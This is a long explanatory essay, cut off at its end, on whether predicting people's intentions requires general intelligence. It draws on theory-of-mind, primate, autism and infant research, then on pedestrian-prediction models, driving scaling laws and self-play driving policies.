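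The theorems show that general agents need world models, but not that dealing with people requires general agents. The goals in Richens and colleagues' proof are either-or navigation tasks that involve no other agents. Richens and colleagues even suggest that such tasks could explain cognitive abilities that other theories attribute to the complexity of social life.

### When does it pay to model another mind?

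Tom Lenaerts and co-authors used an evolutionary model to study a separate question, whether an agent gains anything from theory of mind. They published the study in 2024 and summarise it in *ToM4AI 2026* (2026), a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. In their game, two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or leaves the pot to double. If you expect the other player to take at step six, you should take at step five. If you think they have foreseen that, you should expect them to take at step four, and so take at step three. A player who follows this reasoning to the end takes at once, but people in experiments usually let the pot grow.

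Each simulated player had a starting belief about when to take and a number of levels of reasoning about the other player, with zero meaning no theory of mind. Players tended to copy strategies that earned more. Lenaerts and colleagues found that theory of mind spread when players were imperfectly rational and uncertain about larger gains to come. At the settings that best matched human behaviour, two levels of reasoning were the most common and more than three were rare, even though extra levels carried no penalty. The players' starting beliefs were too optimistic about how long the game would last, and they offset this by reasoning about the other player, which led them to take earlier.

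Better reasoners don't have an advantage in every model. Lenaerts and colleagues cite a 1993 model by Dale Stahl in which players with more levels of reasoning did no better than players who happened to make the right move.

In the 2024 game, players benefited from theory of mind without needing broad knowledge. They needed to know only the rules and the payoffs, and two small numbers defined a player's strategy. A supplier bargaining with a buyer also has to guess how far ahead the buyer is thinking, but isn't told the payoffs.

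## How do people read intentions, and does the skill depend on general intelligence?

The simulated players Lenaerts and co-authors studied had theory of mind and almost no other abilities. No animal is like that, but species and individuals differ in both social skill and the ability to solve other problems. If the two always went together, social skill might depend on general intelligence, the shared ability psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But if some individuals have one without the other, the two can't be a single capacity.

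### Group life and brain size

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that monkeys and apes are more intelligent than they need to be to find food, and that the extra intelligence evolved for dealing with one another. Unlike food, a monkey's companions form alliances and adapt to whatever it does. If this social intelligence hypothesis is right, the need to predict others has already produced general intelligence at least once.

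The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar tested a later form of the idea, the social brain hypothesis, against brain measurements. In 1992 he found that primate species living in larger groups had a larger neocortex (a region involved in learning and memory) relative to the rest of the brain, while the share of fruit in their diet made no difference. Later studies produced conflicting results about which kind of social life went with large brains. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien notes that one study found the largest brains in monogamous species and another in species where several males and females mate with one another. Both sets of researchers took their result as support for the hypothesis.

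In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), DeCasien and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more species and newer evolutionary trees. After controlling for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eating species had larger brains than leaf-eating ones, while several measures of social life did not predict brain size. DeCasien suggests that fruit may take more intelligence to find and extract, since it ripens in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin. But fruit is also richer food, which helps supply the energy a large brain needs, and this could explain the result even if foraging isn't mentally difficult.

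Newer analyses have restored some of the support for social life as an influence on brain size. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) found evidence for both influences. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*. They found that social life was associated with the absolute size of the brain and the size of the neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. The answer therefore depends partly on which measure of brain size researchers use.

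Measuring brains is also a poor substitute for testing what animals can do. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 animals from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one, which may mean that group life improved a specific skill. Evidence from orangutans points the other way. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans, the more sociable species in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones. With only two species, though, it is hard to say which of their many differences was responsible.

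Even if Humphrey was right about primates, engineers have options that evolution lacked. Evolution had to modify a brain that primates also used to find food and avoid leopards, so a change that improved general learning could help in several ways at once. A company can add a pedestrian predictor to a car without making the car better at anything else.

### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities is larger. The six social tasks included following someone's gaze and working out what an experimenter had tried and failed to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have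 led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children had no overall lead on the physical tasks, and chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to fetch a reward (74% against 23%). Much of the children's lead on the social tasks comes from one task, learning by watching, which makes up a third of the social score. Without it, their lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

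Herrmann and colleagues discuss another reading of their results, that humans may be specialised in inferring hidden causes of every kind, including other people's mental states. The children also did better on physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause, such as working out from a noise where a reward was. If this reading is right, intention modelling is part of a broader ability, and an engineer who wanted only the social part might find it hard to separate.

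The tests may also be at fault. Human experimenters ran all of them, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage, although Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made no significant difference. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than an ape's, and got results largely comparable to the apes'. Either brain size is a poor predictor of these abilities, or the tests don't measure the abilities that larger brains support.

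Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred them to live in human company. So an animal with modest general ability can become good at responding to people, at least in the ways a dog needs to.

Herrmann and colleagues think that social skill contributes more to general ability than general ability does to social skill. Children are unusually good at learning from others, which gives them access to their culture's knowledge, including mathematics. At two and a half, they can already recognise what an adult is trying to do, although they know very little about the world. This is evidence that recognising simple intentions, such as trying to open a box, does not require broad knowledge, but this may not hold for more complex intentions. Children's later growth in general ability also depends on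 years of further learning, which the makers of a narrow system can leave out.

### Differences between people

Autism provides the best-known evidence that social understanding and intelligence can vary separately in humans. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith tested children with a story acted out by dolls, and researchers have since given the test to language models too. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. Only 4 of 20 autistic children got this right, compared with 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, even though the children with Down syndrome had lower mental ages.

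Researchers still dispute what the autistic children found difficult. *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, a 2016 review, weighs evidence for a general difficulty, not limited to reasoning about minds. It contrasts this with studies by Atsushi Senju and colleagues, who recorded where people looked while watching a similar story. Autistic adults who could answer direct questions about beliefs still didn't look in advance to where the character would search. However, researchers have since found serious problems with that looking test.

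Poor theory of mind alongside normal general intelligence could also mean that theory of mind is just the harder of two uses of the same ability. Finding people with good social understanding and low general intelligence would help rule this out. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, seemed to fit that description. They usually have an intellectual disability, but they tend to be talkative and strikingly friendly. Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reported in 1995 that most of those they tested did well on theory-of-mind tasks. In 2000, however, Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan found that children with Williams syndrome did no better on false-belief tasks than other children with similar intellectual disabilities. They proposed that the condition spares the ability to read faces and emotions more than the ability to reason about beliefs.

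So the evidence that the two abilities are distinct is stronger for perceiving people than for reasoning about what they believe. That evidence also concerns intelligence more than breadth of knowledge. Someone with an intellectual disability still knows what buses are for and why people run after them, so none of these studies shows how well a mind without that knowledge would read intentions.

### Tracking what others have seen

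Predicting people may usually take much less than a full theory of mind. In 2009, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that humans have two systems for it. One is slow and flexible, and depends on language and self-control, which may be why children don't reliably pass Sally's test until they are about four. The other is fast but limited, and appears much earlier. They wanted to explain why three-year-olds give the wrong answer about Sally when infants, in some experiments, seem to expect the right one.

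The fast system tracks what Apperly and Butterfill call registrations. As *Logistic Mixed Models to Investigate Implicit and Explicit Belief Tracking* explains, a registration links a person to an object and its location until the person comes across the object somewhere else. After Anne moves the marble, Sally's registration still links it to the basket, so an observer can predict where Sally will look without representing a belief as such.

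A car could do much the same by recording which vehicles each pedestrian has looked at and where those vehicles were at the time. It could then predict that someone who last checked the road five seconds ago will step out in front of a van that has appeared since. But registrations don't represent how someone understands what they see. If a woman walks into the road towards a robotaxi because she mistakes it for the one she ordered, her registration of its position is accurate but doesn't explain why she is approaching it.

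The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that even this much machinery may be unnecessary. In the infant experiments, babies look longer at an event that supposedly contradicts a character's belief. Heyes thinks they do so because the colours, shapes and movements in that event differ more from what the baby has just seen, according to *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025). Others have suggested that infants learn a rule about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them.

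One experiment fits these simpler accounts well. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced the character with a newcomer who had seen nothing, and 16-month-olds still expected the newcomer to act on the first character's belief. This is also hard to explain with registrations, which are supposed to belong to a particular person. *Are All Beliefs Equal?*, a brain-imaging study by Kovács, Kühn and colleagues (2014), challenges the two-systems account in a different way. It found that adults who track beliefs spontaneously use brain regions that are also active when people reason about beliefs deliberately, so the two systems may not be separate.

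Many of the original infant findings have failed to replicate. An influential 2007 experiment reported that 25-month-olds looked in advance to where someone with a false belief would reach. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 160 toddlers, the original materials and the participation of two of the original authors. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place even when they didn't have to consider anyone's belief, so the method could provide little evidence for or against an understanding of beliefs. Senju's studies of autistic people used the same method.

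An international group called ManyBabies 2 then designed a new test. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues gave it to 521 toddlers and 703 adults (*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, 2025). In their cartoon, a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In one version the bear sees all this, and in the other it is away when the mouse hides and moves. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the researchers measure which exit the viewer watches.

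Adults clearly took into account what the bear knew. The study's full results in Zimmer's dissertation imply that, counting only looks at the two exits, adults spent about 58% of their looking time on the mouse's side when the bear knew where the mouse was and 38% when it didn't. For toddlers the figures were about 56% and 66%, a difference in the wrong direction. In the earlier rounds, where the bear always knew where to go, toddlers looked ahead to the correct exit. They could predict an action from a goal, but gave no sign of adjusting for what the bear had missed. A driver who could only predict actions from goals might foresee that a man will run for his bus, without considering that he hasn't noticed the car.

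These failures weaken the evidence that infants have a fast system, but engineers can program a car to track what each pedestrian has seen whether or not infants do anything similar. The adult result is robust, but it is weak evidence of how little the skill requires, because adults watching a cartoon bear can use all their other abilities.

### Spotting hazards on the road

Driving researchers have looked for a similar split between social and other skills. In a hazard perception test, people watch films shot from a driver's seat and press a key when they see danger developing. Several countries use such tests for licensing, and scores predict drivers' risk of crashing. Sheppard, Ropar and colleagues (2010), in *Brief Report: Driving Hazard Perception in Autism*, showed ten films to 23 autistic men and 21 comparison participants. The danger came from a visible person in half the films and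 from a car in the other half. The autistic men identified fewer hazards involving a person than the comparison group did, but just as many involving a car. They were also slower to respond overall.

If that result were reliable, it would suggest that part of driving draws on a social ability that the rest doesn't need. But *Attentional Differences in a Driving Hazard Perception Task in Adults with Autism* (Sheppard, van Loon and colleagues, 2016), a second study of young men who couldn't yet drive, did not find the same split. Its 20 films included ten social hazards, such as a man jogging across the road because a friend has waved to him and another rushing across to a bus stop. The median participant identified eight of the ten in both the autistic and the comparison group.

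Eye-tracking did reveal a difference, but it appeared with both kinds of hazard. Autistic participants first looked at the source of the danger later than the comparison group did, by about 0.3 seconds when it was a person and 0.4 seconds when it was a car. Once they had looked, they responded just as quickly. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants may have had a poorer idea of where hazards were likely to appear. Another possibility is that the cars were social hazards too, since each had a driver with intentions.

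The same study offers a small test of whether the skill depends on intelligence. Participants with more autistic traits took longer to look at hazards (a correlation of 0.55), while IQ was only weakly related to this delay. However, IQ and autistic traits correlated about equally strongly with the number of hazards identified, at roughly 0.3, and neither correlation was statistically significant. With around 35 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect of intelligence.

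Research on people who already drive is also inconclusive. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested 32 licensed drivers on eight hazards in a simulator. Non-autistic drivers reacted faster to pedestrians than to vehicles, while autistic drivers reacted equally fast to both. But in a student thesis, Horemans found that drivers with autistic traits perceived hazards as well as other drivers did. Autistic people can also have trouble with parts of driving that seem to involve no mind-reading. Sheppard, van Loon and colleagues (*Difficulties predicting time-to-arrival in individuals with autism spectrum disorders*, 2016) asked people which of two approaching cars would reach a junction first, and autistic participants made more mistakes on straight roads.

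These studies show that people who differ in how they attend to others can mostly recognise the same dangers, but not whether they do so by inferring intentions or by noticing that somebody is moving towards the road.

### Deciding who goes first

Drivers and pedestrians also have to influence each other, because each is waiting to see what the other will do. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* (2025) summarises research in which 84% of people questioned at a zebra crossing without traffic lights said they tried to make eye contact with drivers. Their behaviour suggests that the vehicle's motion mattered more. Of the pedestrians observed, 46% waited until vehicles had stopped, 18% waited until they had slowed down, and only 2% crossed without waiting for any reaction. In the other 34% of cases, the vehicles didn't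 give way at all. A separate study found that fewer than 1% of vehicles gave pedestrians an explicit signal, such as flashing their headlights.

Eye contact still has some effect on drivers. The same summary describes a study in which drivers approached a crossing faster and braked less smoothly if the pedestrian hadn't made eye contact with them. Drivers seem to interpret eye contact as a sign that the pedestrian means to cross.

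Pedestrians may stop looking for a driver's gaze when it is no longer informative. In *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle*, a 2022 survey, people said they would check for eye contact less often if the person at the wheel of an automated car was passive and not watching the road. A driverless car therefore may not need a substitute for a human face if it slows early enough for people to see that it is giving way.

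Motion reveals less about intentions when everyone is nearly stationary. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (2018) notes that road users turn to non-verbal communication mainly at low speeds, when it is unclear who should go and they have to negotiate. A model of what the other person expects the car to do would be most useful in these encounters.

Even then, people may manage with incomplete information. *Confident but incomplete* (2026) examined deadlocks at T-junctions, where a driver had priority over one car but had to give way to another. Compared with drivers from the left who stopped, those who went first without stopping were much less likely to have looked at the car with priority over them and more likely to have looked at the car that was supposed to give way. They broke the deadlock by going ahead, and the other drivers had to adapt. A driverless car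 could copy this tactic with very little understanding of people, but it would rely on the other drivers to notice and wait.

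## How small a model can share the road with people?

A driverless car can work out where everyone nearby might be in the next few seconds and choose a safe path among them, without reading intentions the way people do. Engineers can train a neural network to do this on recorded or simulated traffic, then compare networks of different sizes. They usually measure size by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A million parameters take up about four megabytes, roughly as much as a photo from a phone. A network that small has little room for knowledge of bank rates, dogs and bus timetables, so if it could drive well among people, driving would not require much such knowledge.

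### From prediction to planning

Most of these networks work from a simple overhead diagram of the scene rather than camera images. Perception software builds the diagram from sensor readings, representing each road user as a box with a position, size, heading and speed. The prediction model receives a few seconds of history for each box, often with lane edges, crossings and traffic lights, and outputs a path for each road user over the next few seconds.

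A pedestrian usually has more than one plausible path. Someone walking towards the kerb may stop there or cross the road, and either is more likely than the average of the two, which would leave them standing in the middle of the lane. Many models therefore output several possible paths. Researchers measure the distance between the predicted path and the one the person took, and when a model offers several paths, they often count only the closest. This overrates models that spread their guesses widely, because a real car has to act before it knows which guess was right. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024) point out in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* that extra guesses can also do harm. If one unlikely path has a person on the pavement stepping into the road, the car may brake unnecessarily.

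Planning means choosing the car's own path. The simplest method is to predict what everyone else will do and then plan a path around them, but this fails when people respond to the car. A driver waiting opposite may stay still if the car edges forward and go if it hesitates, so no single prediction is right in both cases. One remedy is to predict the movements of all road users together, including the car. Another is to train a policy, a rule that turns each situation into an action, by trial and error among road users who react to the car.

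### Walking in a straight line

In 2019, a very simple rule predicted pedestrians' movements better than the neural networks of the time. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues assumed that everyone keeps walking in the direction and at the speed of their latest movement. They tested this rule by predicting 4.8 seconds ahead for 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, including university campuses and pedestrian zones. Its average error was 0.39 metres, against 0.44 metres for the best network that made a single prediction. With 20 guesses each, a version of the rule that varied the direction at random also had a lower average error than the best network (0.28 metres against 0.32), although the network did better in three of the five scenes.

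Schöller and colleagues found that the networks did so badly partly because they had memorised the layout of their training scenes. In one scene most people walked up and down the image, while in the others most walked across it. A basic network trained on the others had an average error of 1.59 metres in that scene. Giving it relative movements instead of absolute positions, and rotating the training paths at random, cut the error to 0.30 metres. The networks also did just as well with only the latest movement as with a longer history.

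Information about other pedestrians didn't help either. Predictions did not improve overall even when the researchers gave the networks the true future positions of each person's twelve nearest neighbours. Either people rarely change course much because of one another, or they do so in ways these networks couldn't learn.

The straight-line rule still wins on some data but not on all. Zabolotnii and colleagues tested four networks on recordings from an automated car in the Estonian city of Tartu. When each method was allowed one guess, the rule had an average error of 1.61 metres, compared with 1.75 for the best network. But the networks had been trained on other datasets, so the test partly measured how well they worked in a new place. *TrajEvo* (2025) reports that on the scenes Schöller and colleagues used, the rule with random variation is still among the best simple methods, but specialised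 networks now do better.

A network trained on pedestrians in traffic clearly beats the straight-line rule. *Snapshot* (Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a network with only 140,000 parameters on a large set of recordings made from vehicles. Its average error over six seconds was 0.57 metres, against 0.79 for the rule. It also beat three leading models that used five times as much history. The map helped most. Removing it raised the error by about eight centimetres, while removing all information about other road users raised it by about two. So the network improved on the rule largely by learning how people move around lanes and crossings.

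These averages are little help in judging how well the rule predicts what a person standing at the kerb will do. The rule predicts that the person will stay there indefinitely. That is correct for most people over the next few seconds, so the rule gets a good average score, but it is wrong about anyone who steps out in front of the car.

### What happens as the models grow

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined how much a driving model gains from being larger. The study used about 447,000 hours of human driving from cities including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Its models used five seconds of history to predict the next eleven seconds for eight road users (drivers, cyclists or pedestrians) at once.

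The method resembles the way a language model writes a sentence. It divides movement into small standard steps and predicts the next step for each road user from everything that has happened so far:

P(*A*₁, …, *A*_T | *S*) = ∏ₜ ∏ₘ P(*a*ₜᵐ | all earlier steps, *S*).

Here *S* is the scene at the start, *a*ₜᵐ is the step that road user *m* takes at time *t*, and *A*ₜ is the set of all eight steps at that time. The ∏ signs mean multiplying the probabilities over all times and road users. The eight road users move independently within a time step, but each can respond to what the others did earlier. If a cyclist swerves, the car behind can brake a moment later. Running the model repeatedly produces many possible futures.

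Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. They measured error by how improbable each model had considered the movements that people actually made. For the best model at each level of computing power, *C*, this error roughly followed

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞,

where *b* is negative. The first term is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks it by the same proportion. The second is a floor that no amount of computing removes. The floor may reflect real unpredictability in what people do, but the researchers suspect that it comes mainly from limited data, overlapping training examples and the basic information that the models receive about each scene.

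The best use of ten times as much computing power is to make the model about four times larger and train it on nearly three times as many examples.

Predicting recorded traffic well doesn't guarantee good driving, because a car that makes a small mistake ends up in a situation not in the recording. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore also ran closed-loop tests, in which the model drives in a simulator and its actions affect what happens next. After a little extra training to follow a route, each model sampled 128 possible paths every tenth of a second and followed the start of a path that was close to the others and made good progress. Some of the surrounding road users repeated their recorded movements, and others were simulated and could react.

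As the computing power used in the original training increased, the number of failed runs fell in much the same way as the prediction error. Earlier research had often found that models that predicted better did not drive better, but it had compared models that differed in many ways besides size. The number of failed runs is a limited measure of safety because it counts both collisions and runs in which the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

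Learning to predict other people's driving was useful for driving. Models trained without data on the Waymo car's own movements could still predict those movements reasonably well, and ten miles of observing other drivers was as useful as two to three miles of direct demonstration.

For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving may need "less knowledge building and retrieval and more spatial reasoning". If so, that would be evidence against the claim that predicting people in an open setting requires broad knowledge.

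But they also offer a different explanation. Most driving is uneventful, so a model may need many examples to learn the less common manoeuvres, which would favour using computation to train on more data rather than to make the model larger. Language may also be the exception, since earlier research found that it needed larger models than other kinds of data did. And these models could not have used much general knowledge even if they had it. They represent a bus as a moving box, and receive neither the "out of service" sign on its front nor the wave of a friend across the road. Their small size shows how much a model can learn from movement and road layout, but additional information might make broader knowledge worth storing.

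### Learning to drive without people

Self-play is a more extreme test. The system learns by interacting with copies of itself, so it can learn to drive without any recordings of human behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026), one of several recent projects to train driving policies this way, explains that self-play is attractive because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, which produces harder situations that nobody has to design.

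In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a six-million-parameter network on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years at the wheel. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Their simulator, Gigaflow, rewarded each road user for reaching its destination and staying in lane, and penalised collisions, harsh acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs.

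The same network controlled every moving car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, but each had different weights on its rewards. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. None could see the others' destinations or reward weights. Gigaflow therefore contained a small version of the problem of reading intentions. Other road users' motives were hidden, but they always came from the same short list, whereas a real pedestrian's motives do not.

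Without further training, this network beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which used recorded scenes from real roads. In the largest, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were avoidable and its own fault. But in both real-road benchmarks, the other vehicles followed versions of a simple rule for keeping a safe distance. The results therefore show that the network could handle recorded road layouts and starting positions, but not that it could drive among drivers who respond as people do.

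In Gigaflow itself, the trained network averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But the other road users in the simulation were copies of the same network, all set to prioritise safety, so this figure mainly measures how well the copies coordinate.

A driving policy that coordinates well with copies of itself may still fail with people. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of the successes of self-play have been in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A perfect chess strategy is safe against any opponent. In traffic, people mostly share the goal of avoiding a crash, and many different conventions would let them do so. Cars that all keep left can drive safely among themselves but may crash when they meet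 people who keep right. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

One way to rule out strange conventions is to add rewards until the policy drives normally. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) counts nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues instead used a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a small amount of human driving data. Their network had only 650,000 parameters.

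They first trained a separate network, called the anchor, to imitate 30 minutes of driving by people. They then trained the main network through self-play, with a penalty for straying from what the anchor would do. Training minimises

*L*(θ) = *L*_PPO(θ) + λ E[ D_KL( τ(· | *o*) ‖ π_θ(· | *o*) ) ].

The first term comes from a standard method of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and lowering it makes rewarded actions more likely. In the second term, *o* is what the car observes, τ gives the anchor's probability for each action, and π_θ gives the main network's. D_KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. E averages this over the situations the main network gets into, and λ, which was 0.075, sets the penalty's weight.

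Suppose the anchor gives waiting at a junction a probability of 0.9 and going 0.1. D_KL is zero if the main network gives the same probabilities, 0.37 if it gives each action 0.5, and 1.76 if it swaps the anchor's probabilities. The main network can still depart from the anchor if that earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. Researchers had earlier used this kind of penalty to train systems for the board game Diplomacy.

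Cornelisse and colleagues tested the networks in 10,000 new scenes, each nine seconds long, in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements. They compared the networks with SMART, a leading imitation system. They counted a collision as "at fault" if the controlled car caused it.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
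| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a system that imitated the full dataset. Increasing the data to 30 hours made no clear difference to that rate. But the networks trained with the penalty left the road more often than the one trained by self-play alone.

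The human data can't have taught the network most of what it knew about driving. On its own, the 30-minute anchor reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes. The data seems mainly to have changed the style of driving that self-play produced. Without the penalty, the network reached its destination in 3.8 seconds on average and squeezed through narrow gaps. With it, the network took 6.4 seconds, kept a greater distance and gave way more often. Its collisions were also less severe, with 2% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without the penalty.

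Cornelisse and colleagues used some human information beyond the thirty minutes, because they took road layouts, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes. The self-play-only network had this information too, so the comparison between the two networks is fair, but both learned in traffic situations that people had created.

### People who cannot react

Recorded road users can't react to the car, which makes the test harder in some ways and easier in others. If the car slows down, a recorded driver behind may hit it, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. But recorded people also never take advantage of a timid car or get confused by an odd manoeuvre. To check how much this matters, the researchers also trained networks among the recordings. These networks had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, which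 is better than any result in the table, but they did worse when every road user could react.

A collision rate of 0.7% would also be far too high for a real car. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so that rate means one at-fault collision for roughly every 20 minutes of driving. In the 200 most difficult scenes the rate rose to 2.1–2.8%, though Cornelisse and colleagues think some of those collisions were physically almost impossible to avoid.

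The network's input was also very limited. For each of up to 31 neighbours, it received a position, a size, a heading and a speed. It had to tell pedestrians from cars by their size and movement, and it received no information about traffic lights. But the data it did receive was unrealistically precise. According to *Pictura* (2026), few if any on-board sensors could supply the information that policies trained by large-scale self-play rely on.

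Newer projects are trying to close this gap. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies on images of the simulated road instead of lists of objects. *Pictura* also draws the scene from the driver's viewpoint, but leaves out appearance entirely to keep the simulation fast. A policy trained on such images can learn how a pedestrian looks at different distances, but can't learn anything from their face.

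### A trial run for Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), a group in Tartu, tried to prepare self-play policies for their city's streets. They trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters on a detailed map of the city, without human driving data. They then set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter.

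The cars had learned to avoid each other in a way that worked among copies but ignored the human rule, partly because Sisask and colleagues had not penalised crossing a stop line. Their map didn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, and they didn't want the car to stop when nobody was coming. In a separate benchmark, they reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In most of them the car didn't need to give way to anyone, but in 14% failing to stop created a dangerous situation.

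The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When pedestrians were already walking across, it gave way in 85% of cases, usually by driving past behind them, and drove across in front of them in the other 15%. At some red lights, it avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to get around the stop line.

Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In training, some vehicles faced almost no penalty for crashing, and about half of all collisions involved at least one of these vehicles. Penalizing the other vehicle more heavily for crashing made little difference.

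These policies scored far below Gigaflow's on the benchmarks they shared. Gigaflow's network was ten times larger, which may be one reason, but in early experiments Sisask and colleagues found that larger networks did little better. The amount of practice differed much more. Of their two networks, the one that was better at completing routes had the equivalent of 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow's.

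### How much breadth does ordinary traffic need?

The mistakes in Tartu were mostly about conventions, such as who goes first at a junction, and some of these are easy to teach. A penalty for driving through a junction on red would close the traffic-light loophole. Giving way is harder to define. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general way to determine whether a car did it, and they suggest combining self-play with human driving data. Cornelisse and colleagues' results suggest that a small amount of this data might help a lot. For ordinary traffic, then, the premise that modelling intentions requires broad models of the world and of society looks too strong. Most encounters seem to require good spatial prediction and knowledge of some local customs, and a few megabytes can hold a useful amount of both.

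But the parameter counts leave out the perception software that a real car needs to produce the boxes. That software must distinguish, for example, a cyclist from a picture of one on the side of a van. Reducing people to boxes also discards much of what makes them hard to understand. In the input to Cornelisse and colleagues' network, a police officer directing traffic would be a small, almost stationary box in the middle of the junction, with nothing to indicate that the officer was signalling the car to stop. Adding a "police officer" label and a list of hand signals would solve that case, but only if the developers anticipated it.

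The tests are also far too short to include many of the odd situations that motivated the premise. Ten thousand nine-second scenes add up to 25 hours of driving, or perhaps 1,000 kilometres, which is about a thousandth of the average distance American drivers cover between police-reported crashes. Rare cases that matter a great deal to a working robotaxi service could be missing altogether. The simulated pedestrians also hadn't had time to adapt to driverless cars.

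## Why do working robotaxis draw on general models?

A taxi fleet drives far enough to encounter unusual situations that short simulated tests leave out. Waymo's cars cover over four million miles a week.

Suppose drivers encounter a police officer waving cars onto the wrong side of the road once every 100,000 miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year will encounter this about once every eight years. A fleet that drives four million miles a week will encounter it about 40 times a week.

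At that rate, engineers could soon collect enough recordings to train on. It is harder to collect enough recordings of rarer situations. If there were a thousand kinds, each occurring once in ten million miles, the fleet would meet any one kind only about 21 times a year, but it would meet at least one of the thousand kinds 400 times a week. Its recordings would contain few examples of each, and the cars would still have to do something sensible every time. Waymo now covers part of this gap with models that learned about the world from material other than driving.

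### The fast route and the slow route

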